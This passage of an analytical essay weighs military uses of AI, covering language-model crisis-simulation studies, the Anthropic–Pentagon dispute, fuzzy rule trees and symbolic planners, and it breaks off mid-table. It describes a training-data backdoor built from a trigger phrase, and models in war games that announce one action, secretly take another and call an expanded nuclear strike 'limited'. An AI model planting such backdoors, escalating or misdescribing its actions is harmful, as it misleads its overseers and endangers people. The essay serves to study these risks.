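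Supporters of military AI also argue that rivals will not wait to use it. OpenAI, for example, cites potential adversaries' growing use of AI as a reason for working with the Pentagon. Competition from rivals is a good reason to fund research, but it justifies putting a model in a weapon only if the model makes the weapon work better.

### Advice in simulated crises

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how inconsistently five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave advice in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each model had to recommend a course of action to the president in its own words. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1, compared all 190 pairs of answers, and repeated this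 20 times for each model.

Their inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. In a calibration test on ordinary questions, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more to mean that two answers differed in content. By this measure, all five models gave inconsistent advice, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

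The score measures how much answers differ, not whether they are wrong. One answer might stress talks at the United Nations and another the readiness of the fleet, and both could be sensible. Two human advisers might differ just as much. More worryingly, for most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency at temperature zero than random sampling had. Removing the randomness would therefore not make the advice dependable.

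A much larger study with newer models followed in August 2026. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, then varied the country being advised and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which has developed a language model for military users.

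In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. They chose a nuclear option in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers. The table shows how often the five answers to an escalation prompt agreed.

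| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

These figures slightly overstate the effect of chance, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so the five prompts were not strictly identical. But the models' answers were spread fairly evenly over the five positions on the list, so the order probably explains little of the disagreement.

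How often the answers agreed also depended on the question. When the question was whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, almost every answer was no, and all five answers matched for 99 per cent of prompts. The models were inconsistent mainly on close choices, where a commander would be most likely to want advice.

A tester who asks each question once can easily miss such behaviour. If a model recommends a nuclear option in 10 per cent of its answers to a prompt, even a set of five answers will contain no such recommendation about 59 per cent of the time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

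Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of choices when the country being advised was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and many answers on China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The study has no human baseline, and its multiple-choice format leaves out options such as asking for more information. In a smaller test that allowed the models to reject all five escalation options, they did so in 19 per cent of answers.

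Models escalated much further when they played against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14 cases, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Gemini once deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly replaced some choices with more extreme ones to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

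GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when it had a deadline. It used them as one of the six sides it played without a deadline and as all eight it played with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, however, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Payne's results look far more alarming than those of Jensen and colleagues, partly because he counted the games in which a model used nuclear weapons, while they counted single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap may reflect the competitive setting, in which each model played a leader who could win or lose. An adviser to a real government would not normally be in that position, so the games are weak evidence about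 how often a model adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

The written reasoning in these games also illustrates the problem with relying on a model's own explanations. Just before a defeat at the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An officer who read only that explanation would have underestimated the scale of the action.

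*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had also found sudden escalation when models ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, with no reliable pattern. The problem has therefore continued beyond at least one generation of models. Newer models have already replaced those in both 2026 studies, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

### Poisoned training data

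Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of samples an attacker must poison stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Large models are therefore easier to corrupt than they would be if the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the text.

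The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but 100 documents did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of that model's training text.

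The planted behaviour was almost harmless, because a user would notice gibberish at once. An enemy would prefer a model that gave a plausible but wrong location for a missile launcher, and the experiment did not show that 250 documents could achieve this. Nor did it test models as large as those now in military use. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, and later get the trigger into a message that the military model reads. The study does show that a huge training set does not protect a model by itself.

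### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four American AI companies, including Anthropic, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, later demanded the right to use the companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

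In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He also said the department had declined Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability. His position is close to Cummings's on weapons without human control, but he would allow many uses that her ban excludes. Anthropic sells these models, so his admission that they are unreliable runs against its commercial interest, although it may also benefit from a reputation for caution.

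Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Michael was objecting over who should decide how the armed forces use a model, and he did not answer the claim that the models are unreliable.

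On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The next day OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons among the uses it forbids, but the contract bars the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for autonomous weapons without banning them.

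OpenAI relies more on a technical barrier. It provides its models only through the cloud, keeps its own staff involved, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but one with a working link could in principle take orders from a model in a data centre, so the barrier also depends on OpenAI noticing and blocking such use. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the dispute has given momentum to start-ups that want to put models directly into weapons.

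In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to exclude the company's products from defence contracts. In August a federal court in California overturned one designation, ruling that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one.

In that case, according to the law firm Steptoe's note *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Both sides have therefore argued that the model might fail in military use, Anthropic because it could attack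 the wrong target and the department because it might not respond. The court did not decide whether language models are reliable enough for weapons.

Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October. On 20 November, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) records. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement, which lists operational planning among Claude's existing military uses.

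Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the dispute over company red lines distracts from the models' inaccuracy. She says their accuracy is often about 50 per cent, but no single figure can describe models that do so many different tasks. Her broader point is sound, because requiring a human to be in charge does not make the models' advice more accurate.

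### Decision support and weapon control

The known military uses of language models are mostly decision support. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Cyber operations are a partial exception because a model that writes and runs attack software may cause damage without a separate weapon. Harris and Cho report that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

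There is much less evidence of language models controlling weapons. Cummings cites a partnership between OpenAI and the defence company Anduril to detect and respond to aerial threats, but the December 2024 announcement only stated plans. She also mentions a private stunt in which a person connected ChatGPT to a gun that obeyed voice commands, after which OpenAI cut off his access. The autonomous drones now in service generally rely on image recognition and conventional flight control.

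A language model that only gives advice can still contribute to a death. If it leaves a hospital off a list of protected sites, the officer who approves a strike may never learn of the omission. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the spread of modern AI into many military tasks is a more urgent problem than autonomy, and calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. Such a law would help only if the officer had enough time and independent information to notice that the hospital was missing.

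## Fuzzy rule trees as a replacement

A fuzzy rule tree makes decisions with short if-then rules about named quantities such as distance and speed. A person can read the rules, and a computer can sometimes prove that they will never produce a particular behavior. Engineers at Thales, which sells the method, have done such proofs on a small problem from a computer game. Their main published demonstrations do not compare fuzzy trees with deep neural networks on the same task. In those demonstrations, other software had already converted the raw data into named quantities, which is the work a neural network does in target recognition.

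### How fuzzy rules reach a decision

An ordinary rule sets a sharp limit on a measurement. If it treats friendly troops as safe when they are at least 400 metres from a target, troops at 399 metres count as unsafe. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, replaces the sharp limit with a membership function that gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well a label such as "safe" fits a measurement.

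Suppose a gun's software rates the safety of a shot by the distance from the target to the nearest friendly soldier. The degree to which safety is "high" rises in a straight line from 0 at 100 metres to 1 at 600 metres, and the degree to which it is "low" is 1 minus that number. At 200 metres, safety is therefore 0.2 high and 0.8 low. These numbers measure how well each label fits and are not probabilities, so the soldier does not have a 20 per cent chance of being safe.

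The software also estimates how effective the shot would be, in this case 0.7 high and 0.3 low. It has one rule for each combination of effectiveness and safety labels. The rule for high effectiveness and high safety outputs 100, meaning fire, and the other three output 0.

A rule counts for more when its conditions fit better. A common choice is to treat "and" as the minimum, as Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, a review from Norway's defence research establishment, explain. The rule that votes to fire therefore has a strength of 0.2, the smaller of 0.7 and 0.2. The software then averages the votes, weighted by strength:

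bid = Σ (strength × vote) / Σ strength

| Effectiveness | Safety | Vote | Strength if safety is 0.2 high | Strength if safety is 0.9 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| High | Low | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Bid** | | | **20 / 1.4 ≈ 14** | **70 / 1.2 ≈ 58** |

The gun fires only if the bid is above 50, so at 14 it holds fire. Suppose an enemy deceives the sensor so that the soldier 200 metres from the target appears to be 550 metres away. The software then rates safety as 0.9 high, the bid rises to 58, and the gun fires, even though every rule has worked as its designer intended.

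This example is small enough to verify by hand. If safety is "high" to a degree below 0.5, it is more "low" than "high". The rule for high effectiveness and low safety is then at least as strong as the rule for firing, whatever the effectiveness, so the bid can never exceed 50. But the proof covers only the reported distance, so it doesn't protect the soldier if the sensor is deceived.

### Splitting a problem into a tree

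A complete fuzzy system needs a rule for every combination of labels, so *k* labels for each of *n* inputs require *k*^*n* rules. With five labels per input, four inputs require 625 rules and 100 inputs require about 10⁷⁰. Kelly Cohen, a University of Cincinnati professor who worked on the method, said in the university press release *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016) that no computer on Earth could handle a hundred inputs unless engineers first broke the problem into smaller decisions.

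*Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced a method that uses many small fuzzy systems, where the output of one can become an input of another. In ALPHA, a later air-combat program, one small system combines an enemy aircraft's distance with the altitudes of both aircraft to estimate the threat's effective range. Another combines that range with the enemy's bearing and rate of turn to set how defensively ALPHA flies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

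In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) built a fuzzy rule tree with 150 rules to control a few units in the strategy game StarCraft II. A single fuzzy system with the same ten inputs and four outputs would have needed 39,062,500 rules, too many for their computer's 32 gigabytes of memory.

Splitting the problem also discards information. ALPHA's estimate of effective range is a single number, so a near threat and a distant one at a different altitude can give the rules that use it the same input. To test the effect of splitting, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips controlled a tank with one larger system instead of three small ones, which raised the number of tank rules from 75 to 625. The larger system scored slightly better by the end of training, but they trained each version only once, so the difference could be luck.

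### Tuning by evolutionary search

Engineers usually design the tree's structure and let a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection, set the rules and membership functions. The algorithm represents each candidate tree as a string of numbers. In the gun example, the string 1000 could mean that only the rule for high effectiveness and high safety outputs "fire". With the string 1100, the rule for an effective but unsafe shot would also output "fire".

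The search starts with a population of candidate strings, often random, and scores each in a simulator. The program then makes new strings by combining parts of existing ones, with better-scoring strings more likely to be used, and changing a few numbers at random. It repeats this for many generations. Unlike neural network training, the search does not need to calculate slopes, so it can choose between separate options such as "low" and "very low".

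For StarCraft II, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips evolved 60 candidate trees over 50 generations. The same tree could do well in one battle and badly in the next, so they ran each candidate three times and kept its worst score, for a total of 9,000 battles. If each of the 150 rules could reach any of five conclusions, there would be about 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets of rules. The search examined at most 3,000 of them, so it could find a good tree but had little chance of finding the best one.

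Ernest, Arnett and Phillips describe the search as non-deterministic and expect further runs to give different results. To make it repeatable, a developer would have to fix the random seed, as with a neural network, and also remove the variation between battles in the game. The objection that two training runs of a neural network produce two different systems therefore applies to genetic fuzzy trees as well. A finished tree gives the same output for the same input, as the 2015 paper points out, but a trained neural network can do so too.

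The fuzzy tree's advantage is that a developer can run the same proofs on every newly trained version, so two versions may differ and still both meet the safety rules.

### ALPHA against a retired colonel

Psibernetix, Nick Ernest's company, began developing ALPHA, the system that made genetic fuzzy trees famous, with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015. ALPHA was built to control uncrewed fighters in simulated combat beyond visual range. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes battles in which ALPHA flew four red aircraft against two blue ones. All six aircraft had the same flight performance, but the blue side had longer-range missiles and support from a radar plane. ALPHA had no advance information on how many enemies it faced.

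Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, took control of the blue side in October 2015. He had been an instructor and an air battle manager (an officer who directs fighters from the ground or from a radar plane), and had flown in several types of fighter. He easily beat the laboratory's previous control program. Against ALPHA he tried repeatedly but never shot down an aircraft, and ALPHA shot him down every time. Reilly adds that ALPHA later beat other experts, even with handicaps in speed, turning, missiles and sensors.

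These results suggest that a fuzzy tree can handle a complicated tactical problem, but few details have been published. The 2016 paper does not give the number of engagements with Lee, and Reilly gives no scores for the other experts. If Lee lost ten times in a row, for example, his chance of winning each engagement could still have been as high as 26 per cent, by the 95 per cent confidence standard that testers apply to failure-free trials. Ernest, Cohen and colleagues called their findings preliminary and promised formal results in later publications. Seven years later, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips still cited the 2016 paper when they described ALPHA as "super-human".

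Lee was also not an independent judge, because he is one of the paper's six authors and helped devise ALPHA's tactics after an early version had often suffered heavy losses. He may have known ALPHA's methods better than a real opponent would, which would make his defeats more impressive, but he also had a stake in the project's success. He was outnumbered two to one. According to the paper, ALPHA usually had more aircraft to offset its weaker missiles, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from better decisions.

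Some of the publicity went further than the paper. Reilly reports that ALPHA could take in all the sensor data and direct four aircraft in less than a millisecond. Ernest, Cohen and colleagues measured an average of 6.5 milliseconds for the whole process, including receiving and organising the data, which the shorter time leaves out. Both times are far shorter than a human pilot's reaction time. Ernest more modestly described ALPHA to WVXU, a Cincinnati radio station, as a controller for "a very specific problem". A US defence information site carried DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016) but labelled it as external, non-government material, so it is not an official assessment.

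Neural networks have had a similar victory. In August 2020 a neural network that the company Heron Systems had trained by trial and error beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a DARPA contest. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the contest, streamed the final live, so outsiders could at least confirm the score. Five rounds are also a small sample, and a pilot who would win up to 45 per cent of the time could plausibly lose all five. The contest was a close-range duel between single aircraft, so it doesn't show which method would do better at ALPHA's task.

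### Proofs about a StarCraft battle

The StarCraft II study is much better documented. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips trained their tree to command a human force of six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank against 16 zerglings, fast alien insects that fight at close range. The tank's shells also injure friendly units near the target. When the game's standard software controls both sides, the human force loses, with an average of at least seven zerglings surviving. The trained tree won, and in its best-scoring battle it lost only two marines. It gave more than 70 commands a second. The researchers call this performance "likely superhuman" but report no scores for human players, and they acknowledge that speed gave the tree an advantage.

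They then wrote four specifications and checked the tree against them with two existing tools. Z3 is a solver that looks for values that make a set of logical formulas true. jKIND is a model checker, which examines everything a system could do under given conditions. The engineers translate the tree and the specification into formulas, and the tool either finds an input that breaks the specification, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists. In the results below, bids run from 0 to 1.

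| Specification | Result after training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Give very low priority to healing a healthy marine who is not under attack | Failed: the healing bid was 0.30 and had to be below 0.25 | Changed one rule's conclusion from "low" to "very low" |
| Give a marine very low priority for shooting a nearly dead enemy that another marine is already attacking | Passed | None |
| Do not let the tank hit a weakened friendly unit unless the shot would do very high damage to the enemy | Failed: the firing bid was 0.55 and had to be below 0.50 | Lowered the scores for shot safety |
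| Never let the tank hit a friendly unit | Failed, with the same counterexample | Further manual tuning |

The healing fault shows what proofs can add to testing. The tree had won its training battle despite the fault. In a smaller battle that the researchers set up to expose it, the medical aircraft first healed the healthier of two wounded marines, and the other died. After the repair, both survived. The faulty rule was also easy to find, because the counterexample led directly to it and the rule was readable to an engineer. Correcting the equivalent mistake in a deep neural network would normally require retraining and retesting it.

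The tank specifications show how much depends on the wording. The rule about weakened units, as the researchers encoded it, covers only units with between 15 and 40 per cent of their health. In the demonstration, the repaired tank still shelled a group of zerglings around a nearly dead marine and killed him. This did not break the specification, because his health was below 15 per cent. Someone could easily add such a case to the specification, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

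The strictest specification prohibited the tank from hitting any friendly unit. The tree met this requirement, and in the demonstration the tank held fire while the zerglings surrounded a marine. The zerglings killed all the marines and then reached the tank, which cannot hit targets close to it, and the mission failed. An armed force might still prefer a weapon that never hits its own side, but it would have to accept that holding fire can lose the battle. The study gives no score for the repaired trees in the original battle with 16 zerglings, so the effect of the repairs on overall performance is unknown.

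The proofs also cover only the fuzzy tree, not how units move or how much damage they take. They show that the tank will hold fire whenever its inputs indicate possible harm to a friendly unit, but they don't guarantee that every marine will survive. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips suggest adding parts of the game to the model so that a proof could guarantee, for example, a minimum number of survivors, though they expect this to be much harder.

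### Whether the trees are transparent

Thales quotes Ernest as saying that its systems are "entirely transparent". But in the StarCraft paper, he and his colleagues make the weaker claim that fuzzy logic allows engineers to build explainable systems but does not make a system explainable by itself. They chose inputs and labels that people could understand. Their tree can show, for example, that a marine has a very high bid for a target because the target is nearly dead and nobody else is attacking it. The system issues 70 commands a second, so a person could read such explanations only after the battle.

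Research outside Thales supports the weaker claim. Magdalena (2019) argues in *Semantic interpretability in hierarchical fuzzy systems* that splitting a fuzzy system into smaller ones makes it easier to understand only if the values that pass between them have a meaning. ALPHA's effective range meets this condition, since a pilot knows what it is. But a tree can also combine inputs into values that mean nothing to a person.

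To process the 10,000 pixels of a small greyscale photograph in pairs, a tree would need 9,999 two-input systems. With five labels per input, it would have about 250,000 rules, some 40 times as many as DEC's unwieldy expert system. A computer could run such a tree, and a person could read any one of its rules. But the value that combines two neighbouring pixels would have no natural name, so nobody could follow the path from the pixels to the label "tank". The tree would be nearly as opaque as a neural network, and it might not recognise tanks.

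Researchers were also still debating how to measure the readability of fuzzy trees. *Interpretability indices for hierarchical fuzzy systems*, a 2017 conference paper, treated even the comparison between trees and single fuzzy systems as an open question. *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2020) still listed measurement among the remaining challenges. Without an agreed measure, a buyer has to judge each tree individually.

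Outsiders have little opportunity to do that with the StarCraft tree. All three researchers were Thales employees, and they say they cannot openly share the trained model, the fuzzy-logic software or the search program. They offer only the game maps, on request. A customer with a licence may be able to inspect its own tree, but independent researchers cannot check the published proofs.

### Whether other methods can match the proofs

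Ernest's claim that only fuzzy trees can be verified or certified is too strong. Engineers can also prove properties of neural networks, especially small ones with few inputs. The game tree is also small, made up of systems with two inputs each. The study does not test whether verification would still be practical for a tree as large as ALPHA.

There is also no sharp mathematical boundary between fuzzy systems and neural networks. *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, argues that a common type of fuzzy system, whose rules conclude with a number or a formula as the gun's do, is functionally equivalent to neural networks and several other kinds of model. Where a fuzzy system and a network compute the same function, any guarantee about the outputs of one also holds for the other. The StarCraft tree's rules conclude with fuzzy labels instead, so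 the result doesn't apply to it directly.

Fuzzy trees nevertheless have a practical advantage. They have named inputs and few rules, so engineers can write a specification such as "never fire if friendly troops are at risk" in the same terms as the tree itself. A fair test of this advantage would compare the time needed to verify and repair a fuzzy tree with the time needed for a small neural network that has the same ten inputs.

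### Whether they perform as well

The same announcement from Thales quotes Ernest's claim that performance is "as high as with other AI methods". The published demonstrations do not test this. In 2015 Ernest and colleagues trained a squadron of simulated drones to defend itself with lasers and missiles, and wrote that no published method was easy to adapt for comparison. ALPHA beat the laboratory's earlier program, which the 2016 paper does not describe as a neural network. The StarCraft study compares its tree only with other fuzzy designs, and states that it did not aim to show a difference in performance between fuzzy logic and any other method.

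Ernest and colleagues cite one comparison, in which Jagielska and others found that genetic search produced better fuzzy rules than a method based on neural networks. But both methods produced fuzzy systems, so this doesn't show that fuzzy systems match deep networks.

Of the 24 groups of studies in the Norwegian survey of air-combat programs, three-quarters used neural networks and only Ernest's used fuzzy trees. Fashion and convenient software may explain this as much as performance does. Gorton and colleagues also found that no simulator appeared in more than three of the studies and that many teams built their own, which makes scores hard to compare. But one team trained a neural network partly in AFSIM, ALPHA's simulator, so a direct contest between a neural network and ALPHA looks feasible there.

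With data such as photographs, the main obstacle is still the number of inputs. *Optimize TSK Fuzzy Systems for Classification Problems*, a 2019 paper by supporters of fuzzy methods, presents a way to train fuzzy systems on large datasets with many inputs. But it acknowledges that the rules' conditions become very complicated with very many inputs, and it leaves the readability of the resulting systems to future research.

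It also describes a numerical problem in systems that multiply memberships instead of taking the minimum. If each of 10,000 pixels fits its label to a degree of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If this happens to every rule, the weighted average becomes zero divided by zero. Thales advertises its toolkit for problems with many inputs, but the published air-combat example has just over 150, all of them already meaningful quantities.

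### Whether the toolkit is easy to use

Ernest says Thales aims to make something complex simple, and a finished tree may well be simpler to inspect and adjust than a neural network. A soldier could understand the change from "low" to "very low" in the healing rule. But someone would have to repeat the proofs after such a change, because fixing one problem can cause another. For the tank, the engineers had to decide which of three connected systems to alter, and they chose the one that kept the rules' meaning clearest.

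Building a tree takes much more expertise. The StarCraft team designed the tree's structure, wrote the specifications in a formal logic, ran the verification tools and used its knowledge of the game to make repairs. The team describes formal methods as costly and difficult to apply, and says that choosing specifications is one of the hardest parts. Thales offers to train its customers, help them develop an application or build it for them, so some buyers evidently need specialists. Research on explanations has also not reliably shown that people make better decisions when they can see a system's reasons.

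### Who supplies the inputs

In the StarCraft study, the game supplied the tree with each unit's health and identified the friendly units a shell might hit. On a real battlefield, people or software would have to work that out from cameras, radar and radio reports. ALPHA had a more realistic task, because its simulated sensors were noisy and occasionally failed. But the simulator had already combined the sensor data into positions, speeds and estimated missile ranges, so ALPHA did not have to recognise an aircraft in an image.

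A fuzzy tree could replace the software that decides whether to fire and still depend on a neural network to identify the target. If the tree received its contacts from one of Thales's deep-learning radars, a proof that it never fires at birds would hold only when the network labelled the birds correctly. The tree would make the firing decision easier to check, but a painted pattern or an unfamiliar viewing angle could still cause the network to misidentify the target.

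Having few inputs gives some protection. In the gun example, an enemy has to push the reported distance past 500 metres, an error of more than 300 metres, before the bid exceeds 50. If the position came from a radio beacon, a faint change spread over thousands of pixels would not achieve this. But an enemy who can forge the beacon's signal can report any distance. Thales advertises fuzzy logic as robust to randomness, uncertainty and noise, which are different from an error chosen by an enemy.

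An enemy can also exploit the rules directly. Ernest, Cohen and colleagues expected human pilots to try strange or suicidal manoeuvres to confuse ALPHA, and they built an interface that let people fly against ALPHA and look for weaknesses. One of ALPHA's rules changes the distance at which it fires if the enemy keeps evading its missiles. A pilot who knew this might dodge the first few shots to make ALPHA wait until it was closer before firing again.

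## Hand-written rules, planners and neuro-symbolic hybrids

Symbolic AI works with facts and rules that people write down. It chooses actions mainly with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of steps from the present situation to a goal. A planner can guarantee that its plan works if it starts from a correct description of the world. In 2024 planners also solved far more problems than language models did, but by 2026 the best language models had caught up. The guarantee is still an advantage, but a planner in a military system will often depend on a neural network for its description of the world, and a plan based on even one wrong label can be fatal.

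### How rules and planners reach an answer

A rule system has a store of facts, a store of if-then rules and an engine that applies the rules to the facts (Hagos and Rawat, *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, 2024). Suppose a ship's system has two rules. One labels a contact "unidentified" if it sends no transponder code and is outside the civil air corridors. The other alerts the watch officer if an unidentified contact is heading for the ship. The engine applies the rules until they produce no new facts. The same facts always lead to the same alert, and the officer can trace it back through both rules.

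A planner also needs a list of possible actions. Suppose a lorry has to carry ammunition from a depot to an outpost. The action "drive from X to Y" has two preconditions: the lorry must be at X, and a road must connect X and Y. Its effect is that the lorry is at Y and no longer at X. If *s* is the set of facts that are currently true, the planner may use an action only when *s* contains every fact the action requires and none that it forbids. The action then produces a new set of facts:

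*s*′ = (*s* − facts the action removes) ∪ facts the action adds

The planner tries sequences of actions until it reaches a set that includes the goal, "the ammunition is at the outpost". The plan is valid because the planner has checked the preconditions of every step. Many planners are also complete, which means they will find a plan if one exists, or establish that none does, given enough time and memory.

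Both guarantees apply only to the written model of the world. If a bridge has collapsed but the model still lists the road across it, the planner may send the lorry to the bridge.

The search can also take too long. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a program must rearrange stacks of labelled blocks by moving one block at a time. Five blocks can form 501 different arrangements, and ten can form almost 59 million. Planners estimate how far each arrangement is from the goal so that they don't have to try them all, but they can still fail to solve large problems.

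### Strategic Computing and the objection of 1984

Carchidi recounts that symbolic methods were central to an earlier Pentagon program, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Under it, the agency planned a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

In 1984 the computer scientists Severo Ornstein and Brian Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that such systems tend to "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", because designers cannot foresee every circumstance. They added that relying on these systems creates a false sense of security. Under the ship's two rules, for example, an airliner with a broken transponder that leaves its corridor to avoid a storm will trigger the alert if it heads for the ship, even though both rules have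 worked as their designer intended. The designer could add a rule about storms, but DEC's expert system became extremely difficult to change as its rules multiplied.

A rule system fails when the world differs from what its designers imagined, which is the symbolic counterpart of distribution shift. Reviewers can, however, read the assumptions in the rules and look for missing ones. The symbolic half of any hybrid has the same weakness, so adding rules to a network does not by itself prepare it for situations its designers did not foresee.

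### The 2024 planning comparison

Carchidi's main evidence that symbolic systems are more dependable comes from a research group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview with Fast Downward, a classical planner. The comparison used 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and then the same problems disguised by renaming the objects and actions.

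| Version of the 600 problems | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 97.8% | 100% |
| Disguised names | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings as names | 37.3% | 100% |

The planner took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds with ordinary names and longer with disguised ones. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it solved only 23.63 per cent of them.

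The researchers also altered 100 problems so that they had no solution. The model correctly labelled 27 of them as impossible, but for 54 it produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. If a commander asked such a model for a safe route when none existed, it would probably propose an unsafe one.

Carchidi mistakenly describes the disguised problems as having "incomplete knowledge". They contained all the same information under different names, so the experiment doesn't show that a planner copes with missing facts. Carchidi also reports that Fast Downward solved all the longer problems. This is plausible, since none had more than 20 blocks, but the tables in the two studies give its scores only for the standard sets.

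### What newer models can do

The comparison gives very different results with newer models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models and planners on 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. A separate program checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. The table compares Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners.

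| Problems (45 of each kind) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
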